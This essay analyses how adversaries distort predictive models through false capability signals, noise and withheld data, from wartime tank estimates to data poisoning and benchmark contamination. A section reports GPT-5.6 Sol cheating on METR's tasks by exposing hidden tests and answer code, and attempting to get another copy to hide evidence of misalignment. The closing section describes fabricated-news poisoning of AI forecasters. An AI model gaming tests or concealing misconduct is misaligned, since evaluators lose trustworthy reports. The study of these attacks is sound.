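# Manipulating predictive models with false capability signals, injected noise and withheld data

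## How an adversary can reach a predictive model

A predictive model is any procedure, statistical or human, that turns evidence into an estimate of something not yet known. Weather services use predictive models, as do banks that score loan applicants and intelligence officers who read cables to guess a rival's plans. The forecaster is whoever runs the model and acts on it, or advises those who do. In war, markets and computer security, some of the forecaster's evidence comes from an adversary, a party that gains when the estimate, or the action based on it, is wrong.

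An adversary can manipulate a predictive model by faking signs of strength or weakness, adding noise to the evidence, or withholding data. None of this requires breaking into a computer, and armies did all of it long before computers existed. Machine learning has created more opportunities for it, because many systems now learn from material that anyone can publish.

### From the factory to the decision

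During the Second World War, the Allies wanted to know how many tanks Germany built each year. *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) describes how analysts at the American Embassy in London estimated this from serial numbers on German equipment. They put 1942 production at 3,400 tanks, while the accepted figure was about 18,000. German ministry records, which became available after the war, supported the lower estimates. For June 1940, for example, the serial-number estimate was 169 tanks a month, the combined British and American intelligence estimate was 1,000, and the ministry's count was 122.

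The data behind a predictive model starts with events. A rival's factories build tanks, and its army sends them to a front where the enemy captures some. The rival controls nearly all of these events. It can build wooden tanks, keep new types of tank out of the fighting, or drive the same brigade past a foreign attaché twice.

A rival writes the records that its activities leave, so it can falsify or omit them, but doing so also disrupts its own work. German tanks carried chassis, engine and gearbox numbers, makers' names and inspectors' stamps, and many had log books. The German army needed the markings to trace faulty parts to their maker and to order the right spares, so a false number would mislead its repair depots as well as the enemy. After 1940 the tank makers replaced their names with three-letter codes for security, but this helped them little. Krupp's Magdeburg plant filed its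 name off the old nameplate and stamped the code on the same plate, and the army's inspectors went on using the same personal stamps.

The forecaster draws two sorts of data from the records. Training data are past cases used to learn how evidence relates to the quantity being forecast, and fresh inputs are the evidence on the case at hand. The estimate for the Panther tank shows the difference. Shortly before the Normandy landings, the analysts had only two captured Panthers. They read the mould numbers on the wheels' rubber tyres and worked out how many moulds each tyre firm was using. To estimate tank production from the number of moulds, they asked British manufacturers what a mould could produce. They also used the ratio of moulds to tanks for three other German models, whose output they had already estimated. Those three models were the training data, and the two Panthers were the fresh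 input. The analysts estimated production of 270 Panthers a month for February 1944, and the true figure was 276. Germany could have spoiled this estimate by putting false mould numbers on either the other models or the Panthers, and with only two Panthers in the sample, it would not have needed many.

A rival can influence the estimate itself only if the model includes a human, as it usually does. An analyst's prior beliefs are part of the model, and a rival can shape them through the newspapers. Ruggles and Brodie blamed the inflated tank figures on a myth of German invincibility, which Nazi propagandists had built on the victories in Poland and France. It is hard to say how much of the error came from propaganda, because the older estimates also rested on pre-war data that analysts had scaled up from British or American experience, and that method could have gone badly wrong on its own.

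The last stage is strategy. Production estimates helped the Allies time their invasions and choose bombing targets. A rival can watch such choices for clues to what its enemy believes, such as which plants it bombs. The forecaster may also be estimating the rival's preferences rather than its capabilities, and the rival can fake preferences through its actions, much as it can fake capabilities by building dummy tanks.

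The same holds for modern systems. INSS, an Israeli institute for security studies, points out that an attacker can sometimes plant bad data where developers will probably collect it later, without touching secret networks or finished models. An ordinary cyber operation usually needs access to a protected system, and propaganda needs an audience. Corrupted data needs neither, since the user may see only the output of a system that has already taken it in.

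### The three methods

The definitions are these:

- A false capability signal is evidence produced to make an actor or system look stronger or weaker than it is.
- Injected noise is data added or altered to make the evidence less informative, without pushing the forecast towards a chosen value.
- Withheld data is true evidence that an adversary keeps from the forecaster.

Suppose a rival numbers its tanks 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a forecaster is equally likely to capture any of them. If the forecaster has *k* tanks and the highest number is *M*, the standard estimate of the total is *M*(1 + 1/*k*) − 1. This adds the average gap below *M* to *M*, because the unseen stretch above *M* is probably about as long. With four tanks numbered 14, 32, 48 and 60, the estimate is 60 × 1.25 − 1 = 74.

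Now the rival abandons a wreck with a forged plate numbered 120. The forecaster then has five plates and estimates 143 tanks. If the rival instead keeps its newer tanks out of battle, and the forecaster captures only numbers 14 and 32, the estimate drops to 47, although both plates are genuine. To inject noise, the rival could stamp every tank with a number drawn at random from an enormous range, so that the plates carry no information about output. A forecaster who notices will stop using the plates, but one who doesn't will get an estimate that is far too high, because the formula depends heavily on the highest number. Noise can therefore bias an estimate even though nobody chose the direction. It differs from a false signal in the adversary's purpose, which the forecaster often cannot see.

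*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) divides the same attacks into two types. In its set-up, a victim builds a model from public data about the state of the world and uses it to choose actions. In input spoofing, an opponent fabricates evidence and gets it into that data. In input filtering, the opponent hides true evidence, so the events the victim sees are no longer a fair sample. Manheim's example of filtering is a financial firm that makes its revealing trades privately or in a "dark pool", a venue that keeps orders out of public view.

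Filtering is the same as withholding data, and a false capability signal is a form of spoofing. The scheme has no separate category for noise. Manufactured noise would count as spoofing, which reasonably describes what the opponent does but hides a difference in the result. A forged plate leaves the forecaster confident in a wrong estimate, whereas random plates may leave it with no usable estimate.

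Manheim adds that in some systems an opponent who cannot generate arbitrary false data can get similar effects by filtering the real data. In the tank problem, a rival that cannot forge a convincing gearbox can still withhold data by leaving a tank at home. He also describes a variant of spoofing aimed at forecasters who choose where to collect data. If the forecaster sends reconnaissance flights to whichever site seems most informative, the rival can prepare a site that seems very informative.

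### Hard cases

A wooden tank put in a field to raise the enemy's count is a false signal. Real tanks can also be used as decoys, though they fit the definition less clearly. If one brigade drives through three towns and observers report three brigades, every tank they saw was real. This is still a false signal, because the rival produced the sightings to look stronger. Manheim draws a stricter line in markets. A trader who posts orders he means to cancel is spoofing, but one who really buys, to set off a price rise and profit from it, has changed the market itself, and Manheim puts him in a separate class. The stricter line seems less useful for estimating strength, since the count is wrong either way.

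A flood of contradictory reports counts as injected noise only if an adversary produced or added to it. Allied analysts had so many conflicting reports from secret sources and interrogations that they could find support for any output figure at any German plant. Ruggles and Brodie do not claim that Germany planted these reports, and rumour, guesswork and prisoners who wanted to please could also have produced them. If an adversary does plant reports and they mostly lean one way, the flood is a noisy false signal rather than injected noise.

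Suppose the rival's statistical office stops publishing its monthly series on steel output. If the office still compiles the figures but keeps them secret, it is withholding data. If it stopped collecting them to save money, the forecaster has lost a source but no one has deceived it. An intermediate case is an office that stops collecting the figures so that foreigners cannot see them. It seems right to call that withholding too, because the mills still keep their own records, though the office also loses the figures for its own use.

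Selective release is the case people most often misclassify. If the rival publishes accurate figures for its best factory and nothing for the other nine, it has disclosed data, but the damage comes from the nine missing reports, so this counts as withheld data. If the rival also says the factory is typical, it sends a false signal too. A seller can likewise manipulate online reviews by posting false ones or by discouraging unhappy customers from writing any. Manheim mentions both in a single example of spoofing, although by his own definitions discouraging reviews looks more like filtering.

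### During training or at the moment of prediction

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on learning systems. Its reference vocabulary comes from NIST, the United States standards institute. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), separates attacks by the stage at which they happen. In a poisoning attack, the adversary interferes while the model is learning, for instance by inserting or modifying training samples. In an evasion attack, the adversary leaves the trained model unchanged and alters an input so that the model gives a wrong answer. For example, stickers on a road sign can cause a vision system to misread it.

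In the tank problem, false mould numbers on the three comparison models would have been poisoning. The analysts would have learned a wrong ratio of moulds to tanks, which would have distorted every later estimate that used it. False numbers on a captured Panther would have been evasion, and would have distorted only the Panther estimate. Evasion can use simple techniques. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images.

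If a system looks things up when someone asks a question, an adversary can also alter a document or web page that the system will read at that moment. NIST's taxonomy calls this capability resource control. Sources disagree on whether to call such manipulation data poisoning. NIST's summary of the 2024 edition used "abuse" for planting incorrect information in a source that an AI system then absorbs, and distinguished it from poisoning. INSS counts manipulated knowledge repositories as data poisoning. The broader usage suits forecasting better, so data poisoning here means altering the data that a model learns from or retrieves, in order to change its output.

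The taxonomy also sorts attacks by goal. An integrity violation makes the system produce outputs that serve the attacker, and an availability breakdown stops people from using it reliably. These correspond roughly to a directed attack, meant to move a forecast to a chosen side or value, and a destabilising attack, meant to leave the forecaster without a usable forecast. Fabricated news can serve either purpose against a system that forecasts from news reports.

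Vassilev and colleagues define control of training data as inserting or modifying samples, but do not mention removing samples or preventing their collection. Anyone who used this definition as a checklist could remove every forgery from a dataset and still miss the effect of withheld data, as in the estimate of 47 tanks from two plates.

The distinction between training and prediction also becomes less clear when a model keeps learning after release, because the inputs it receives become training data. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to try to shift what Gmail's spam filter had learned, so that other malicious mail would get through. On VirusTotal, which classifies malicious software and, like Gmail, accepts input from the public, someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family, and the service began to misclassify that family.

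### What looks similar and is not

Tampering with the model's code can produce the same wrong estimate as a forged plate. NIST's taxonomy lists control of source code as a separate capability, and Manheim describes a distinct failure mode in which an opponent controls the system the victim runs on or relies on, which includes altering its stored data or labels. In the tank case, this would be a spy in the London office who changes the formula or the card file. Securing the office would guard against the spy but not against plates that were already false when they arrived.

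An adversary who steals a model learns how it makes forecasts, often just by sending it queries and studying the answers. The theft itself changes neither the evidence nor the estimates, but Vassilev and colleagues describe it as usually a step towards other attacks. The tank case shows why. The German codes hid the makers' names, the obvious secret, but left the gearboxes numbered in one or two unbroken series for each type of tank. These were a better guide to tank output than the chassis numbers, which ran in many broken bands. If the Germans had known how their output was being estimated, they would have known to hide the gearbox numbers too.

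A predictive model can also be wrong when no adversary has tampered with the evidence. The London analysts also estimated output of the V-1 flying bomb from the numbers on its components. Their estimate for the period before the first launch against England was 13,000, close to the actual figure of about 12,000. For June and July 1944 they estimated 18,000, but the Germans had probably finished no more than 6,000. The component numbers were genuine, but a shortage of sheet metal had held up final assembly, so they no longer indicated how many bombs had been finished. The analysts could see that their estimates did not fit the rate of launchings, but they found no satisfactory explanation during the war. A hidden stockpile or a run of forged numbers would have produced the same mismatch.

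Their worst tank-related figures were for assault guns on tank chassis, which they underestimated by 71 per cent for 1942 and 62 per cent for 1943. Allied field teams had neglected to collect the markings, and one collector had a reputation for being "Panther-happy". If Germany had been hiding the vehicles, the error would have looked about the same. A separate set of estimates, made at the time from the guns rather than the vehicles, had the level right, but the analysts did not adopt it.

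## False signals of capability

As far as anyone knows, Germany did nothing to cause the low count of its assault guns. A rival that sets out to distort an estimate of its strength can push the estimate up or down. It can bluff by pretending to have strength it lacks, usually to deter an attack or win a concession, or feign weakness by hiding strength it has, usually so that an enemy will leave something unguarded. A bluff has to hold for as long as the rival needs protection, whereas feigned weakness only has to last until it attacks.

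A capability is what a rival can do, and an intention is what it means to do. Capabilities leave physical traces, such as factories, runways and trained crews, which take years to build and are fairly hard to hide. An intention may exist only in a few people's heads, and a government can change it overnight, so a rival can fake an intention with little more than words and restraint. Forecasters often infer capability from intention, or intention from capability. Analysts who think a rival wants a large bomber force will expect it to build one, and analysts who think a rival cannot invade will not take its invasion plans seriously. A false signal about either can therefore distort an estimate of the other.

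*The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) reports another division, drawn from the military literature, between "A-type" deception, which makes an enemy commander less certain, and "M-type" deception, which makes the commander more certain of something false. False capability signals are normally M-type, while A-type deception is closer to injected noise.

### What makes a signal credible

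In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence gave the standard account of when to believe a signal that its sender has reason to fake. Employers can see an applicant's degree but not their ability. If studying is easier for able people, there may be a length of study that only they find worth completing. The degree then identifies them, even if it taught them nothing. The political scientist James Fearon applied similar reasoning to disputes between states in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). A leader can "sink costs" by paying for something up front, such as mobilising troops, or "tie hands" by making a public commitment that would be damaging to abandon. Fearon was mainly concerned with signals of intentions, but the same reasoning applies to signals of strength.

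Let *B* be what a rival gains if the forecaster believes it is strong. Let *W* be what a weak rival loses by staging a display of strength, and *S* what a strong one loses. The display is credible if *S* < *B* < *W*, because a weak rival then loses more by faking than it gains, while a strong rival still benefits from the display. If *W* falls below *B*, weak rivals will stage the display too, and the forecaster will learn little or nothing from it. The loss need not be financial. A missile test in view of foreign instruments is risky for a country whose missiles don't work, because the failure will be visible. A parade carries much less risk, because the missiles aren't launched.

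Conversely, a signal of weakness is credible if a strong rival would lose too much by sending it, as it would by letting foreign inspectors destroy its missiles. A strong rival loses almost nothing by keeping quiet, so quiet is poor evidence of weakness.

### What a display is worth

Suppose the prior chance that a rival is strong is 0.3, and that strong rivals always stage a display. How much a display should raise the estimate depends on *q*, the share of weak rivals that stage one too. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a rival is strong, given a display, is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*q*). It may be easier to imagine 100 such rivals, of which 30 are strong:

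| Share of weak rivals that bluff | Displays in all | Displays by strong rivals | Chance that a displaying rival is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33.5 | 30 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 65 | 30 | 0.46 |
| 100% | 100 | 30 | 0.30 |

In the bottom row, the display has no effect on the estimate. The dangerous mistake is to assume 5% when the truth is 50%. A forecaster who does this will be 90% sure after every display but wrong more than half the time, and nothing in the display itself will reveal the mistake.

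The bluffing rate depends on how much a weak rival loses by staging a display. Suppose a weak rival gains 10 units if the forecaster is certain that it is strong, 5 if the forecaster thinks the chance is 0.5, and proportionate amounts in between. Without a display it gains nothing, because strong rivals always stage one. If staging a display takes 9 units from a weak rival, about 5% of weak rivals will bluff. If more did, the forecaster's estimate that a rival with a display is strong would fall below 0.9, and a bluff would gain less than the 9 units it takes. If a display takes 4.6 units, about half will bluff, and if it takes 3 or less, all of them will.

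These rates apply when the forecaster knows how common bluffing is. If fakes become cheaper and the forecaster doesn't notice, the error is larger than the table shows. When the forecaster still assumes a 5% bluffing rate, a weak rival gains 9 from a display that now costs 4.6, so every weak rival has reason to bluff. The forecaster then reports a probability of 0.90 when the true probability is 0.30.

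Bluffing by weak rivals also hurts strong ones. When half of the weak rivals bluff, an honest display raises the estimate only to 0.46, so a strong rival that wants to deter an attack needs a signal that is harder to fake. Honest warnings can lose their value in the same way, as they did for Israel after repeated false alarms in 1973.

Feigned weakness looks less alarming than feigned strength but may be more dangerous. Suppose weak rivals always keep quiet and strong rivals sometimes do. If 5% of strong rivals keep quiet, the chance that a quiet rival is strong is about 2%. If half of them do, it is about 18%. A forecaster who assumes 5% when the truth is 50% would still be right that a quiet rival is probably weak, but would underestimate the chance that it is strong by a factor of about eight.

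### The bomber gap

In the mid-1950s American officials came to believe that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in long-range bombers. Documents from the time suggest that this belief had a longer history, and that a trick at an air show played a smaller part than in most retellings, which trace the belief to that trick alone.

At the May Day parade of 1954, the Soviet Union showed one Myasishchev M-4, a four-engine jet bomber that NATO named the Bison and that seemed comparable to the American B-52. The National Security Council briefing *May Day* (1955) reports that observers watching rehearsals for the next year's parade saw as many as ten flying in formation. Intelligence officers had not expected series production until the third quarter of 1955, and had expected only 50 heavy jet bombers in service by mid-1957. They now concluded that the Soviet programme was substantially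 more advanced than they had thought. CIA's *May Day Fly-By Rained Out* (1955) reports that rain cancelled the fly-past, but that by 5 May photographs had established that there were at least 13 of the aircraft.

The famous display took place in July, on Aviation Day. According to *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a later CIA history, the same ten Bisons appear to have flown around the reviewing stand in different formations, so that they looked like at least 20. Analysts assumed that some of the force would be out of service on any given day, and so inferred a total of up to 40. The CIA's history of the U-2 spy plane (1992) instead describes more than 30 reported sightings over the spring and summer, all of one group of ten that circled out of sight and came back. Michael Krepon writes in Arms Control Wonk's *The Bomber Gap* (2012) that ten aircraft of two types passed six times and observers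 counted 60.

These versions cannot all be right. *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* adds that the ten were probably every Bison built by then, which conflicts with the 13 in the spring photographs. It also mentions a surprising number of Bisons at the 1955 May Day air display, which rain had cancelled. Some aircraft probably passed more than once, but the exact figures are doubtful.

If the same ten bombers circled back and flew past again, the deception took little more than extra fuel. The first pass was good evidence of ten bombers, but spectators in the stand could hardly have told ten aircraft flying past twice from 20 flying past once. An analyst who had asked what a country with only ten bombers could display would have given the later passes very little weight.

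The larger error was in the projection. The intelligence estimate of March 1956, reprinted in the CIA history, put about 40 Bisons in operational units at the start of that year and predicted some 400 by mid-1959. It also predicted that the number of Bears, a turboprop bomber, would grow from about 35 to 300. Its drafters wrote that they lacked the intelligence to estimate the planned size of the force with satisfactory confidence. They reasoned instead from assumptions about Soviet leaders that the circling aircraft could not have supplied. They assumed that the Soviet Union would feel bound to improve its ability to strike American nuclear forces and would have to rely mainly on aircraft for long-range attacks through 1959, and they concluded that it would put substantial effort into building bombers.

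The Air Force Chief of Staff, Nathan Twining, went further in public, telling a Senate committee early in 1956 that the Soviet Union already had more Bisons than the United States had B-52s. According to Krepon, three months of Senate hearings that year concluded that the Soviet Union would achieve superiority in air power between 1958 and 1960 unless the Air Force got more money.

In July 1956 U-2s photographed nine Soviet long-range bomber bases. CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap* reports that they found no Bisons at any of them, although the Air Force had claimed that there were almost 100. The nine bases were only a sample of the roughly 25 home bases counted in the March estimate, and there were Bisons elsewhere. In May 1957 CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* put 35 to 45 Bisons and 30 to 40 Bears in operational units. The projection for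 mid-1957 had been about 90 Bisons and 130 Bears. The May 1957 force was roughly the size that analysts had thought the Soviet Union already had sixteen months earlier.

Even so, the forecasts came down slowly. The White House's *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster* compares two annual estimates of how many heavy bombers and tankers the Soviet Union would have in 1960: 400 to 600 in the 1957 estimate and 100 to 200 in the 1958 one. The services had disagreed over the 1957 figures. The Army and the Joint Staff thought them too high, the Navy favoured the bottom of the range, and the Air Force held that they covered only bombers. The Air Force had a budgetary interest in a large Soviet threat, though that doesn't show its analysts were insincere. In the end the Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons and concentrated on missiles.

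The CIA's historians seem to overstate the air show's role when they call it the proximate cause of the whole episode, since analysts had already raised their estimates in April and most of the predicted bombers came from assumptions about Soviet aims. The repeated passes are still good evidence of intent to deceive, because it is hard to see why else the aircraft would have circled back out of sight. It is much less clear whether the Soviet Union gained. The scare produced demands for more American bombers. It also helped persuade President Eisenhower to approve U-2 flights over Soviet territory, and the photographs then allowed the White House to refuse the extra B-52s.

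### Israel's assessment of Hamas

While the Soviet Union wanted to look strong, Hamas, the armed movement that had ruled Gaza since 2007, wanted Israel to think it had no interest in a large war. Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023 took Israel by surprise, and in February 2025 the Israeli army presented an investigation of its failures. The army released only a summary, PBS reported, so outsiders cannot check most of the evidence.

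According to the English version of the investigation quoted in NPR's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025), the army had assumed that Hamas was "neither interested nor preparing for a large-scale war". Intelligence officers thought Hamas cared more about governing Gaza than fighting. With hindsight, the investigators concluded that Hamas had systematically used deception to reinforce this belief. Zitun, in *How Hamas outsmarted Israel*, adds that the Hamas leader Yahya Sinwar thought success depended on total surprise.

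This was mainly a false signal of intention. The investigators' word "reinforce" also implies that the belief already existed. Under NATO doctrine, as Ryan and Singer summarise it, planners should reinforce existing beliefs because that is easier than changing them. Ryan and Singer add that an effective way to deceive people is to get them to deceive themselves.

Several of the errors owed little to anything Hamas did:

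- Israeli military intelligence obtained Hamas's attack plan, which it called "Jericho Wall", in 2022. The news agency JNS reports that it dismissed the plan as unrealistic. Hamas had been preparing since 2016 to break through the defences around Gaza.
- After an eleven-day operation in May 2021, the army believed that it had deterred Hamas and had successfully countered its tunnelling. Jewish Insider's *Stuck in a ‘campaign between wars,’ Israel lost sight of its enemy* (2025) describes both beliefs as mistaken.
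- Fewer researchers and collectors had a deep knowledge of Hamas's language, religion, culture and history, according to the same findings.
- The army made no meaningful attempt over the years to question its view of Gaza, as Pittsburgh Jewish Chronicle's *Before Oct. 7, IDF probe shows, Hamas duped Israel* reports. That view included the belief that the border fence and its troops could stop an attack.

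The attack plan is the most revealing item. The analysts set it aside because of what they already believed about Hamas's abilities. Israel had the real plan, so Hamas had not withheld it, and no forged document contradicted it.

Deception and self-deception probably each contributed to both errors, the one about Hamas's intention and the one about its capability, because the two beliefs reinforced each other. To anyone who believed Hamas could not carry out the plan, the plan was weak evidence of what it meant to do, and the belief that Hamas did not want a war made its preparations seem weak evidence of a coming attack. Anything Hamas did to look peaceful therefore also made its plan look less serious.

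Restraint was poor evidence of deterrence in any case, because a group saving its strength for a surprise attack would also avoid a large war. This is the same problem as with the quiet rival, except that Israel also had a document suggesting the group was not deterred.

The army has reasons to slant its account. It is easier to blame a disaster on an enemy's cunning than on one's own neglect, and an investigator who knows the outcome can find deception in almost any ordinary conduct. But the published findings attribute the disaster much more to the army's failures than to bad luck, and the army's dismissal of the plan is a failure whatever Hamas's motives were. On this evidence, Hamas did intend to deceive the army, but the deception would have achieved much less if the army had tested its own assumptions.

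### Decoys in Ukraine

Battlefield decoys are simpler, because the forecaster is often a targeting officer who has to decide within minutes. In August 2022 the Washington Post reported, citing Ukrainian officials, that wooden replicas of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. A replica only has to fool a drone's camera for long enough to attract a missile that costs far more. Weak and strong armies can both afford replicas, so seeing a launcher should be only weak evidence that an army has real ones. An officer who knows that decoys are common may still fire, because ignoring a real launcher could be worse than wasting a missile.

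Recorded sound can work as well as wooden decoys. Ryan and Singer describe a Ukrainian attack near the village of Lyptsi, in the Kharkiv region, in December 2024. Drones first dropped loudspeakers behind the Russian lines to play recordings of Ukrainian voices, making it seem that soldiers were there. Dozens of unmanned ground vehicles then attacked where the Russians did not expect it, clearing mines and firing machine guns, with drones overhead. The Ukrainians took a section of trench without any of their soldiers crossing the line.

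The intent to deceive is plain in both cases, but the effect is hard to measure. The count of missiles came from the side that built the replicas, which had a strong incentive to advertise their success. At Lyptsi, the Russians heard false voices while facing a kind of attack new to them from an unexpected direction, so the outcome does not show how much the voices contributed. Ryan and Singer observe that of tens of thousands of public reports on lessons from Ukraine, only a handful have explored deception. They also cite a 2003 RAND report that found the scientific literature on animal deception richer and more rigorous than the literature on military deception. The US military's European Command partly funded their study.

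### Benchmark scores

Governments and companies usually judge what an AI system can do by its scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring. The scores inform safety decisions and forecasts of AI progress. They can be badly misleading, often without anyone intending it.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from twelve public software projects. A model receives a description of a bug and the code from before it was fixed, and must write its own fix. It succeeds if its code passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after experts had screened 1,699 problems from an older version. Developers soon quoted their scores on it as a standard measure.

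In February 2026 OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models, o3, had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Two kinds of fault make models look weaker than they are. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct repair did not need. One test, for instance, failed any code that lacked a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

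Another flaw makes the models look stronger. The projects are public, and AI developers train their models on public code. OpenAI had one model question three others, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for up to 15 turns per problem. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text word for word for some problems. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI's reviewers thought almost impossible. In one, the model's written reasoning included information from the software's release notes about a parameter that the tests required but the description did not clearly ask for.

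The two faults interact near the top of the scale. The auditors' 59.4% comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If a model that had not seen the answers failed all of those, it could score at most about 84%. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit. At that level, further gains increasingly depend on having seen the answers, so a forecaster who extended the trend would be measuring exposure to the answers as much as skill.

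OpenAI audited only problems that had given its model trouble, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in how the industry measures coding, although it exposed its own model as well as its rivals'. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also reviewed the benchmark and labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

None of this shows that any developer trained on the answers to raise its score, and OpenAI does not accuse any of doing so. Ordinary collection of public code would produce the same result. A benchmark score inflated by accident is a misleading measurement, like the V-1 component numbers that no longer tracked finished bombs. If a developer did add the answers deliberately, the score would become a false capability signal, but it might look exactly the same as one inflated by accident.

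### How long a task can GPT-5.6 Sol finish?

Intent is harder to rule out when the model itself breaks the rules. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR reports a "50% time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

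The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal the hidden tests. In another it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

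| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Counting the attempts as failures assumes that the model could not have solved those tasks honestly, which may underrate it. Counting them as successes treats finding the answer key as equivalent to doing the work. Leaving them out avoids both assumptions but removes all the data on several long and informative tasks, which is why the upper limit is more than five years of full-time work. All three rules also depend on METR having caught the cheating, because any cheating it missed would count as an honest success.

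METR does not regard any of the figures as a robust measurement. It concluded from other scores that OpenAI supplied, and from the long-term trend, that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. A confidentiality agreement gave OpenAI the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

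The cheating was purposeful in the limited sense that the model found routes to a passing score that the tasks did not allow, which takes more than a faulty test or a leaked answer. But METR does not claim that the model was trying to make anyone overestimate its abilities, and it thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The evidence of concealment concerns the model's conduct rather than its abilities. OpenAI told METR of incidents, including some in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment (behaviour at odds with what its developers want). METR also saw the model reason about its test environment, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it than in ordinary use.

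METR took some comfort from the misbehaviour being open enough for OpenAI to detect and report. It wrote that it could become more worried if future models show far fewer such tendencies, because they may have learned to evade detection.

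## Fabricated news and the forecasting systems that read it

Some AI systems now forecast events, such as whether a bill will pass or a share price will rise, by searching the news and reasoning about what they find. Since anyone can publish a web page, an adversary may be able to change such a forecast by inventing a news story, which is a form of data poisoning that targets what the model retrieves.

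Two studies from autumn 2026 measured how well this works. Lu and Zhang (2026) attacked forecasters built on small open models in *The Corroboration Illusion*. Zhang and Stadie (2026) attacked larger models, as well as reconstructions of two leading forecasting systems, in *One Fabrication Is Enough*. Both are preprints, and no outside team seems to have published a reply or replication yet. Their results support each other to some extent, since the two teams worked separately and used different models and news archives.

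### How a language model forecasts from the news

A language model knows nothing about events after its training data ends, so a forecasting system has to supply recent news. Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, built an influential early system, which works like this:

1. The model receives a yes-or-no question, with some background and the rules for deciding the answer. It writes search queries, partly by splitting the question into smaller ones. For an election, it might look up campaign finances and economic indicators as well as polls.
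2. News services return articles. A cheaper model reads each title and the first 250 words, rates the article's relevance, and drops those with low ratings.
3. The cheaper model summarises the remaining articles, and the forecasting model receives the 15 most relevant summaries.
4. The forecasting model writes down reasons for and against, weighs them, considers the base rate, and gives a probability.
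5. The system collects six such forecasts from two versions of GPT-4 and combines them with a trimmed mean, an average that limits the influence of extreme values.

Researchers usually grade these forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. Halawi and colleagues' system scored 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the combined forecasts of human crowds. When they used only the standard version of GPT-4, adding news improved its score from 0.206 to 0.186.

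Later systems search more widely. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several agents each decide what to search for and use the results to plan their next search. A supervisor, also a language model, then reads their forecasts, looks for disagreements, and runs more searches to settle them. Finally, a statistical correction moves the probability away from 0.5, because language models tend to hedge too much. On 76 questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events, search improved the score from 0.116 to 0.085. xAI's system is simpler. According to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, it gives the Grok model a question and tools for searching the web and the social network X, then averages eight forecasts.

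These systems have become accurate enough that people have reason to act on their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that several AI systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. ForecastBench is the institute's ongoing test on real questions. The comparison relies on extrapolation because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024.

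### An adversary who can only publish

In both studies of fabricated news, the adversary knows the question and wants to push the forecast in a particular direction. It can only publish articles, and can't see or change the model, the search tool or the queries. The articles contain only invented news, with no hidden commands to the model. Many earlier attacks on systems that retrieve documents were designed for an adversary who could tune its text against a known search tool.

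People have used the same trick against human readers. Zhang and Stadie cite a false press release from 2021 that announced a partnership between Walmart and the cryptocurrency Litecoin. Litecoin's price rose by about 30% before Walmart denied the story.

A forecaster is right to respond to news. If a regulator really has fined a company billions of dollars, the forecast for its share price should fall. A forecaster that ignored all news would be safe from fabricated stories but could not use real ones. How well a system handles fabricated news depends on how much it allows for the possibility that a story is false, and on whether it can find out.

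### Small models and a large archive

Lu and Zhang took 500 ForecastBench questions whose answers were known and built an archive of 17.4 million English-language news articles from about 10,600 publishers. For each question, a forecaster could search only articles that a web crawler had collected in the 60 days before the forecast date, so it couldn't look up the outcome. The forecasters were models with seven or eight billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which is small by current standards. A model of the same size wrote the fabricated articles.

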